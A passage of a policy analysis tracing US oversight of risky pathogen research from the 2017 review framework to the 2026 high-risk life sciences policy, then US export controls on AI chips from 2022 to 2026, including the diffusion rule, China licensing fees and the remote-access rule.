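NIAID had first funded the two 2018 projects in 2013, before the pause halted their riskier experiments. The committee concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well and recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The GAO checked both grants and found that NIAID had added conditions consistent with the committee's advice, including extra reporting.

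HHS has given two accounts of the 2019 review. An earlier HHS page reported that the committee found some of the risky experiments acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIAID then chose to spend all the money on safer alternatives. The GAO described the case similarly. The two accounts may refer to the same advice, since experiments that need more safeguards are not acceptable "as proposed", but they leave different impressions of who stopped the work. If the earlier page is right, the committee found at least some risky work acceptable in each of its first three cases, and NIAID was stricter than the committee. HHS has not published the advice, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

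Both of the projects that got their risky experiments approved already had NIH awards, and neither of the two later proposals fared as well. This is weak evidence that HHS favoured established laboratories, because picking two of the four projects at random would select the same two one time in six. The 2019 proposal also belonged to an existing network of NIH-funded influenza centres, so its applicant was probably already established. HHS has not identified the 2024 applicant.

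The larger gap concerns projects that never reached the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) found no public figures on how many scientists had withdrawn a proposal after referral. Nobody counted the scientists who dropped a risky experiment before applying, or those whom program officers steered towards a safer one. The official approval rate for encryption exports likewise left out proposals abandoned before a decision.

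The written criteria are better evidence of an advantage for established laboratories than the four outcomes are. A laboratory had to have shown it could work safely, and HHS officials told the GAO that the committee judged this partly by the institution's past compliance with safety rules. A new laboratory has little or no such history. The advantage is incidental, and the criterion has an obvious safety purpose. Tom Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch, critics of the research who had both argued for tighter control during the pause, wanted governments to go further and restrict such work to the smallest possible number of laboratories with exceptional safety records.

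### What HHS kept confidential

The White House had asked agencies to be open with the public "to the maximum extent possible", but only about projects they funded. HHS was therefore following the guidance when it withheld details of projects it rejected. As a result, the public could not compare approved projects with rejected ones, which would have been the easiest way to see what the committee would and would not accept.

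HHS was less open about the approved projects than the guidance seemed to require. It eventually posted a short summary of each and a link to NIH's public database of grants. It did not publish its assessment of the risks and benefits or explain how the committee had applied the criteria. HHS did not announce the first approvals, which became known through a news report in early 2019.

HHS also withheld the reviewers' names, although NIH publishes the membership of the panels that review ordinary grants. According to U.S. Right to Know, the GAO asked for the names several times without success, and the review committee's chair, Chris Hassell, at first refused to give them to the congressional committee that oversees HHS, then supplied some in confidence.

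HHS gave three reasons for confidentiality: staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research, applications contained unpublished ideas that belonged to the applicants, and reviewers would speak more frankly in private. The threats are a serious reason to withhold names, but not to withhold the committee's reasoning. The GAO thought HHS could at least describe the reviewers' qualifications and how they applied the criteria, since officials had already told the auditors some of this without evident harm.

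Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, argued that the usual case for confidential grant reviews did not apply here. If NIH funds the wrong ordinary project, the public loses whatever a better project would have achieved. If it funds the wrong experiment on a pandemic virus, people who had no part in the decision could die. They proposed that HHS should:

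- name the reviewers and draw most of them from universities and nonprofits, so that they did not work for the funder or its parent department;
- publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissent, before it paid out any money;
- require the signature of the NIH director or the health secretary;
- obtain the approval of state public health authorities.

A January 2020 proposal would have let HHS leave out details that could help a scientist's competitors, provided that the reasons for the decision remained clear. That largely addresses the concern about revealing unpublished ideas. The proposal did not address threats to reviewers, but it was written before COVID-19 brought gain-of-function research to wide public attention. The biggest change would have been publishing the assessment before funding was released, because outsiders could then have objected while the decision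 was still open.

### Two evaluations in January 2023

The GAO compared the P3CO review with five features of effective oversight that it had previously applied to nuclear safety, among other fields. It found shortcomings in two, HHS's transparency and its ability to review all the relevant research. It could not assess a third, technical expertise, because HHS would not reveal enough about the reviewers. The GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish whatever it safely could about the committee and its methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it was waiting for advice from the NSABB, the panel that had advised on the pause.

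The board presented its draft report nine days after the GAO's appeared. NSABB (2023) judged that the committee "appears to have the appropriate expertise". U.S. Right to Know reports that the board, unlike the GAO, knew who the committee's members were. The board still thought the public had too little reason to trust the process, and recommended publishing a summary of the main considerations behind each funding decision.

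The board's most important recommendation was to widen the policy's scope. Under the 2017 definition, a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus that infects 100 million people and kills 0.5 percent of them causes 500,000 deaths, while one that infects 10,000 and kills half causes 5,000. Yet an official might decide that the first was not virulent enough to count. The board proposed to cover pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible or at least moderately virulent, if they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also wanted the policy to make clear that the starting pathogen need not be dangerous. NIH's first argument about the EcoHealth grant had depended on that point.

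The board also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and creating a fast review for urgent research. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes, January 27, 2023* (2023) record that Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University, urged great caution about ending the exemptions, because health officials depend on surveillance to find new variants. Kari Debbink, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted any changes to be developed with working scientists. Inglesby supported the wider definition and the call for openness. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that 150 virologists had just published a warning that cumbersome rules could leave people more vulnerable to future outbreaks. Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework* says the board approved its report with minor changes at the January 27 meeting.

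Both evaluations also raised the problem of privately funded research, which the P3CO review did not cover. White House officials could not tell the GAO how much research of this kind was privately funded. In some cases the government depended on laboratories to volunteer information. In April 2021 an official at one institution told the CDC about planned work that could enhance the virus that causes COVID-19. That November the CDC added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list of select agents, the dangerous pathogens that laboratories must register to possess, whoever funds the work. The board repeated its 2016 advice that the same oversight should apply regardless of who funded the research.

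### The policy of May 2024

On 6 May 2024 the White House issued OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. It combined the P3CO review with older rules on dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm.

The policy adopted much of the advice on scope. An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it possible but highly unlikely. The experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would now need review. A pathogen that caused moderate disease could qualify if it was likely to spread uncontrollably, regardless of what the scientist had started with.

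Universities and other research institutions would have gained the most authority. A scientist would first assess whether the policy covered the proposed work and tell the funder. If the funder was considering the proposal, a review board of at least five members at the scientist's institution would then decide whether the work was covered. The board and the scientist would assess the risks and benefits and draft a safety plan. The funder would check the board's conclusion and could overrule it. It would send work on enhanced pandemic pathogens to a department-level committee, which would still only give advice. An official of about assistant-secretary rank, or whoever was legally responsible for awarding the money, would make the final decision.

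This would have given the first judgement to people who knew the laboratory and could watch the work as it changed. But a university wants its scientists to win grants, so it has a reason to read the rules leniently. The policy partly addressed this conflict by excluding board members who worked on a project or had a direct financial interest in it. Scientists could appeal within the university if the board decided their work was covered. Universities had to publish their review procedures but not the details of individual cases, so reviews would have remained largely confidential.

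The policy also set time limits, which the 2017 framework had not. A university would have 90 days to submit a safety plan after finding that a project was covered, and the government would try to finish its review within another 90. A project could therefore wait about six months even if everyone met the deadlines.

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed how they would apply the policy. Many found it ambiguous and feared that universities would interpret the same rule differently. They also objected that it gave them new administrative work without funding. The organisers had invited participants through professional networks. The workshop took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect, so it shows what participants expected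 rather than what happened.

The cost of a review board would have been a greater burden on small universities, although the policy let them use a neighbouring institution's board or a commercial one. Nothing suggests that large universities asked for the requirement to burden small ones.

HHS continued to use the 2017 framework in the meantime. On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. The order instructed agencies to revise or replace the policy, according to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*.

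## The federal funding ban and the new outside review body, 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, also stopped research that was already under way. It required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, in other "countries of concern" and in any country with inadequate oversight. Agencies had to suspend such research everywhere else at least until the White House science office, OSTP, finished a new policy. OSTP had 120 days to write the policy and took 441. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out that universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy.

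The order's definition covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work aimed for or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and "could result in significant societal consequences". It did not define those consequences. An agency head could make an exception but had to report it to OSTP, which would review it with the national security adviser. During the 2014 pause, the head of NIH made the final decision on exemptions.

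NIH was stricter than the order required. *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), its notice of 18 June, barred requests for exceptions, although NIH had released at least seven projects from the earlier pause. The notice also gave grantees 12 days to search their own work for covered research that NIH had missed.

### The dispute over the list

NIH's leaders asked staff at NIAID, its infectious disease institute, to list projects that could meet the definition. The staff compiled the list but then cut the projects that they judged did not meet it, an assessment NIH called inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list, and NIH paused every project on it. This account comes from NIH's own post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces.

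Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe. The two accounts describe the same events but differ on who was entitled to judge whether the studies were safe.

The staff had a good argument that somebody had to apply the definition before stopping a project, because both the order and NIH's June notice suspended research that met it. Memoli's instruction extended the pause to anything that might meet the definition, and left the final decision to be made under a policy that did not yet exist. The leadership's best argument was that NIAID was judging research it had chosen to fund, as it had in 2016 when it let EcoHealth's experiments continue. The 2026 policy later described the order as having suspended "potential" dangerous research.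 This brought the official reading into line with Memoli's, although the word "potential" does not appear in the order's suspension clause.

The pause covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. Treatment Action Group says some of the tuberculosis studies were meant to weaken the bacterium. In a joint letter that July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that NIH was ignoring the safety reviews such research already went through.

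### What the 2026 policy prohibits

OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent that has one of these outcomes and could cause serious harm to society:

1. making the agent more harmful;
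2. disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
3. helping the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The last outcome would rule out reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, the benchmark strain in the risk study that NIH had commissioned during the pause.

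The new policy covers anything biological that can harm a person, animal or plant, or spoil food or materials, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". This is broader than the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework, which were limited to particular viruses or to pathogens that could cause a pandemic in people. The policy defines these consequences as substantial harm to areas such as public health, agriculture or the economy, and gives the example of a surge in admissions that impairs hospitals. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

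### The line between prohibited and "potential"

The policy prohibits research that is intended to achieve one of the seven outcomes, achieves one, or has "a substantial risk" of doing so. It classifies research that "could potentially result in" one as only potentially dangerous, and an agency may fund that research after an outside review. The policy defines "potential" using the 2024 policy's test of a "non-trivial likelihood", but it doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

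Under the 2024 policy, an experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would only have needed review. Now it might need review or might be ineligible for any federal money, depending on whether 30 percent counts as "substantial". Scientists have to judge this before applying.

The policy is also unclear about how much a project's benefits count. Its opening section describes research that nobody should undertake "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the value of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. The policy also does not prohibit developing "essential medical products", but it does not specify who decides which products are essential. A vaccine developer therefore can't be sure whether the prohibition applies.

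### Written attestations and penalties

Before applying for any federal life-sciences grant, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous. A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. If the project might be covered, the scientist also needs an initial analysis of its risks and benefits from an institutional review entity, a university body of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The 2024 policy had called for a similar board, so some of the universities' preparation for it may still be useful.

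If the agency is interested in funding a potentially dangerous project, the scientist and the university body write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that they do not become dangerous. The university body checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. A scientist who thinks a project may have become dangerous must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.

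After a violation, the scientist or the whole university can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving federal life-sciences money for up to five years. These penalties can apply to someone who fails "to recognize and report" an unexpected result, as well as to someone who lies on the form. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception.

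An institution that accepts any federal life-sciences money must also check its privately funded projects against the definitions. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any that are dangerous or potentially dangerous, but it does not have to stop them. The policy acknowledges that ending all such research in the United States would require an act of Congress. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so may affect later applications. The 2025 order had given OSTP 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for privately funded research. More than a year later, the new policy left the question to a working group.

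### A reviewer outside the funding agencies

Potentially dangerous proposals from every federal agency will go to one independent third-party review body. Its members will include officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and intelligence and defence agencies can contribute information. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the papers, where practicable, and the funding agency then decides.

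| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement on whether a project is covered | The funder's staff | The scientist and university, checked by the funder |
| Review of covered projects | A committee of health department officials | One outside body for all agencies |
| Final decision on funding | The funding agency | The funding agency |
| Check on projects that nobody refers | None | The outside body may audit a sample |
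| Approval of each agency's plan for applying the policy | Not required | The Executive Office of the President |

On paper, the health department loses more authority than NIH does. The department's own committee no longer reviews proposals, while NIH can still identify covered projects that applicants missed and make the final funding decision. The policy permits potentially dangerous research "following review and recommendation", so it is unclear whether an agency may fund a project that the review body advises against. An agency might hesitate to do so because it must report on the reviewed projects every year to OSTP, the national security adviser and the White House budget office.

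The White House gains considerable power without deciding individual grants. Every agency needs its approval for the plan to carry out the policy, and OSTP and the budget office can inspect the agencies' records of attestations. OSTP will also review the policy at least every four years. Any more precise definition of "substantial risk" would also need White House approval.

Scientists have no route of appeal under the policy, not even the one within the university that the 2024 version offered.

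### The audit, the annual report and the fast route

Unlike the health department's committee, the new body can look for cases without relying on funders to send them. Each year it may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that a project is not covered. This could be its most important power, because it lets someone other than the funder find a project that should have gone to review.

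But 25 percent is a maximum, and the body may audit none at all. Suppose scientists at one university submit four wrong attestations in a year. If auditors pick 25 percent of all attestations at random, they have about a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. If they pick 5 percent, the chance falls to about 19 percent. They would still have to spot the mistake. It is also unclear from the policy whether agencies will automatically send the body the attestations for ordinary projects, or only those they consider suspect.

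The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security, business secrets or individuals' sensitive information. Even a short report that explained the reasons for each recommendation would improve on the health department's secrecy about its reviews, but it would come too late for outsiders to object before an agency paid out the money. The body must also provide its members' names, though the policy does not specify that it must publish them. The 2025 order also called for a public source of information about suspended awards, where the law allowed it, but the policy does not include one.

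The head of an agency can request a review within 30 days if the research is necessary to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security. The agency must first consult OSTP and the national security adviser. The faster review does not exempt a project from the prohibition. The potential benefits must also exceed the potential risks, which is an odd condition because the agency must reach a view on the main question before it asks the review body for one.

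### Where the body stands

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body. In early December, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, still described it in the future tense. ASPR wrote on its page that a federally funded research and development centre would administer the body, to preserve its independence, and that details would follow. It did not name the centre or any members, and it listed no reviews for 2026.

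Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when the outside review body exists and agencies have issued their instructions to universities. The deadline for those instructions was 17 November. Harvard Medical School's list of new federal research rules, which includes notices up to 16 November, had none from NIH for this policy, and the school advised researchers to keep watching for them. Projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 have waited almost 18 months for a decision, and they cannot get one until the government finishes setting up the procedure.

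Using a federally funded centre would make the reviewers only partly independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as run by contractors but dependent on federal support, and each must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. A contractor's staff would not answer to the NIH officials whose grants they reviewed. But if the health department sponsors the centre, the contractor will depend on NIH's parent department for its work. Proposals for outside auditors of AI companies raise a similar question about who pays the auditor.

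### The case for the change, and the objections

The argument for an outside reviewer is that an agency should not decide whether its own research is too dangerous to fund. Members of the government's biosecurity board made this point in 2016. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Texas A&M Bush School, January 2025) called for a unified and fully independent system. Reason (2025) observed that even the 2024 policy would have left agencies such as NIH to decide which experiments got closer scrutiny. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* argues that a "public-facing" body will judge proposals impartially and that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective policies.

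Many scientists dispute that the standard is clear. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate matters. One of them, Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told journalists in a report carried by Huxiu that the policy could be either too lax or too strict. His criticism is telling because he wanted more regulation and still could not predict what this policy would stop.

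Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further in the same report and called the policy an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy's text does not establish that intention, and ASPR denies that the policy is meant to impede basic or applied research. It is easier to believe that the policy has a discouraging effect. A scientist who wrongly reports a harmless project loses some months to a review, while one who wrongly treats a dangerous project as harmless can lose five years of funding. A cautious scientist may choose another subject, and the abandoned experiment will not be recorded as a refusal.

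ASM has argued that experiments that raise safety concerns are "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. Other experts told Infection Control Today that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less ready for an outbreak (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, had a more mixed response to the 2025 order. Its *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the measures but warned that the order threatened crucial research.

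The paperwork will probably burden small institutions most. In one place the policy requires a review entity only where research might be dangerous, but in another it requires one at every institution that receives "any federal life sciences funding". In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) of FASEB, a federation of scientific societies, tells members that all such institutions must create one. If a college has six biologists, and one leads a project that two others work on, only three are free of a conflict. The college must then find at least two outside reviewers to fill five seats. The new policy also lacks the 2024 provision for using another institution's board. A large university can fill the seats easily. That advantage looks incidental, since established universities and their scientific societies have mostly criticised the policy.

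### The board that Congress could create

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would give the outside reviewer a firmer legal basis by establishing a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senator Rand Paul reported the bill from committee without changes on 17 September 2025. The House version had not moved since its introduction in March 2025, according to CongressDocket, a site that tracks bills.

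The board would be an independent agency within the executive branch. LegisTrack's *Risky Research Review Act* summarises the House bill, under which the board would have nine members and its funding decisions would bind the agencies. PolicySoup's *H.R. 1864 (119th) Bill Overview* lists a budget of $30 million a year from 2026 to 2035, conflict-of-interest rules, and GAO audits.

NIH could not fund a project that this board had rejected, whereas the 2026 policy leaves the final decision with the funder. A later president could rewrite or withdraw the 2026 policy, but could not abolish a board created by law. The auditors, who would work for Congress rather than the executive branch, would regularly examine how the board used its power.

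The bill is more permissive than the 2026 policy in one respect, because the board could approve a risky experiment if it was persuaded that the government should fund it. The policy prohibits the most dangerous category outright and sends only the uncertain cases to review. The bill would also leave the funding agencies some influence over what gets reviewed. Applicants would have to attest to the nature of their research, but the agencies would still refer proposals to the board.

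## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the pathogen rules, which restrict experiments, the US government's controls on AI began with the chips that experiments need. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The department had controlled commercial encryption exports since 1996, and its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now handles both.

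### Chips compared with code

Chips can't be copied the way PGP could, which anyone could duplicate for free once Philip Zimmermann had released it. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The US government can therefore concentrate on a handful of firms instead of every programmer with an internet connection. It also faces less legal risk, since Bernstein's case depended on code being a form of speech.

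Officials can also count chips. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. TPP can be added up across chips, so a rule can cap the total that a country or a data centre receives. The 40-bit limit of 1992 restricted the strength of an exported encryption program but not the number of copies.

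This advantage is greatest when the chips are sold. Afterwards, the buyer can resell them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any.

Laboratories can also learn to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days of continuous use. China also has its own chipmakers, led by Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his estimate is now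 eighteen months old.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China legally by making chips with slower connections, including the H800.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also exceeded a limit on performance density (TPP relative to the chip's area). BIS meant the second criterion to stop buyers from assembling a powerful computer out of many smaller chips.

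In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. For chips, the rules began to depend on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were shipped, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence just as its parent did.

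### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a licence requirement for advanced chips that covered the whole world. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) sets out three tiers:

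| Tier | Who was in it | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in these countries, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
| 2 | All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil | Licences normally approved until the country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 advanced chips, then refused |
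| 3 | Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

The quota was a cumulative total for 2025 through 2027, according to LexBlog. A government could double it by giving the United States certain assurances. Every tier 2 country had the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could receive only as many chips as Estonia.

Small orders did not count towards the quota. A buyer outside tier 3 could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice to exporters, described this amount as far below what was needed to train the most advanced models. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, which ruled out purchases through a distributor.

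Large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had a better route. A company based in tier 1 could apply to become a universal validated end user. It could then build data centres throughout tiers 1 and 2 without a separate licence for each, and its chips did not count against any country's quota. Three limits applied:

- It could keep no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power in tier 2.
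- It could keep no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country.
- An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

Because these limits were percentages, they rose with the size of the company. An American cloud company with a million advanced chips could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the standard quota of 50,000 for the whole country. An American company with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 there. A Malaysian company could apply for a national version of the status, with its own cap, or compete with every other local buyer for chips under the country's quota. Applicants for either status had to meet government standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains and pass a review by several agencies, which is easier for a company with a large compliance department.

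### Who wanted the diffusion rule

Large companies were divided over the rule. If they had united behind it, it would look like an example of Stigler's theory. Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day it was announced, because quotas on its customers would limit its sales. An executive at Oracle, an American cloud company, had already called the draft one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the country's technology industry. Microsoft could have gained as much as anyone from universal status, but in February 2025 it asked the new administration to lift the quantity limits on friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India.

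Anthropic, which develops AI models and buys computing power rather than selling chips, supported the rule. In April 2025 it asked for a lower small-order limit and more money for enforcement, but it also wanted to let well-secured tier 2 countries get more chips. It argued on national security grounds, but it also competes with Chinese laboratories that would have had less compute, so in Yandle's terms it could be both Baptist and bootlegger.

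The rule would have given big American cloud companies an advantage over foreign ones. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the companies steered policy toward that result, and the public positions of Oracle and Microsoft are evidence against this. Sullivan's explanation suggests a simpler origin, which is that officials wanted the largest data centres on American or allied soil and companies already based there were the obvious ones to trust. The advantage therefore looks incidental, although evidence of private lobbying over the draft could change that judgement.

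### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had repeated older guidance.

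The uncertainty mattered most for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described concern that some had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that these subsidiaries had needed licences all along under the 2023 requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) confirms that the requirement had stayed in force.

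The same guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that it did not define the term or say how long the permission would last. Whether a data centre owner with Chinese customers could rely on the permission thus depended on how BIS would later interpret "bona fide".

### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

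Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company by letter that the H20 needed a licence too. The 1992 encryption terms had appeared in a newsletter, but investors learned of the H20 requirement from Nvidia's financial disclosure.

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell such chips to China if they paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December he extended the offer to much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, for a fee of 25 percent, according to JD Supra (2026).

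The licence conditions followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

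- exports would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers;
- the total TPP sent to China and Macau would not exceed 50 percent of what American customers had received of the same product;
- the chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons use;
- the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers, and the exporter would list any remote users in eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran;
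- an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The 50 percent cap favours established sellers. A company that has supplied American customers with a million chips can send up to half a million to China, while a new company with no American sales can send none. The "retail" test for encryption in 2000 also rewarded past sales. Here too, the evident purpose is to keep China's supply below America's, and there is no sign that Nvidia asked for the cap.

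On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain advanced chips, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports. The licence rule does not mention the 25 percent. But it applies only to chips exported from the United States after testing there, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States on their way to China, and the duty can apply when they do. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) lists profit from the China sales among the aims of the rule and the duty. An import duty may also be safer in court than a direct fee, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control statute forbids charging for licence applications.

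In 1996, companies had obtained permission to export stronger encryption by promising to build key recovery. With AI chips, the government now had a financial interest in granting permission, because a 25 percent duty brings in $2.5 billion on $10 billion of chips. NIH also had a stake in the research it was supposed to restrict, but it did not collect money for each exemption. Kessler gave a different reason for the change in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This argument is reasonable because customers who build on Nvidia's chips tend to stay with them, but outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced the decision compared with the revenue.

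### Rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent access to overseas AI chips that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

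The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the remote-access loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The data centre may be anywhere in the world, and BIS counts linked data centres as one. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

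The threshold equals about 750 of the advanced chips BIS used to set the 2025 quotas. If they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, 750 chips could repeat the V3 training run in about five months. V3 is an old model, and frontier models need far more compute, so the limit constrains a laboratory trying to catch up. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would help little with training one large model, because that requires closely connected chips, but it would help with running finished models for customers.

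Recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat. They can run on the same chips as other AI models, so somebody will have to check which kind a customer is running.

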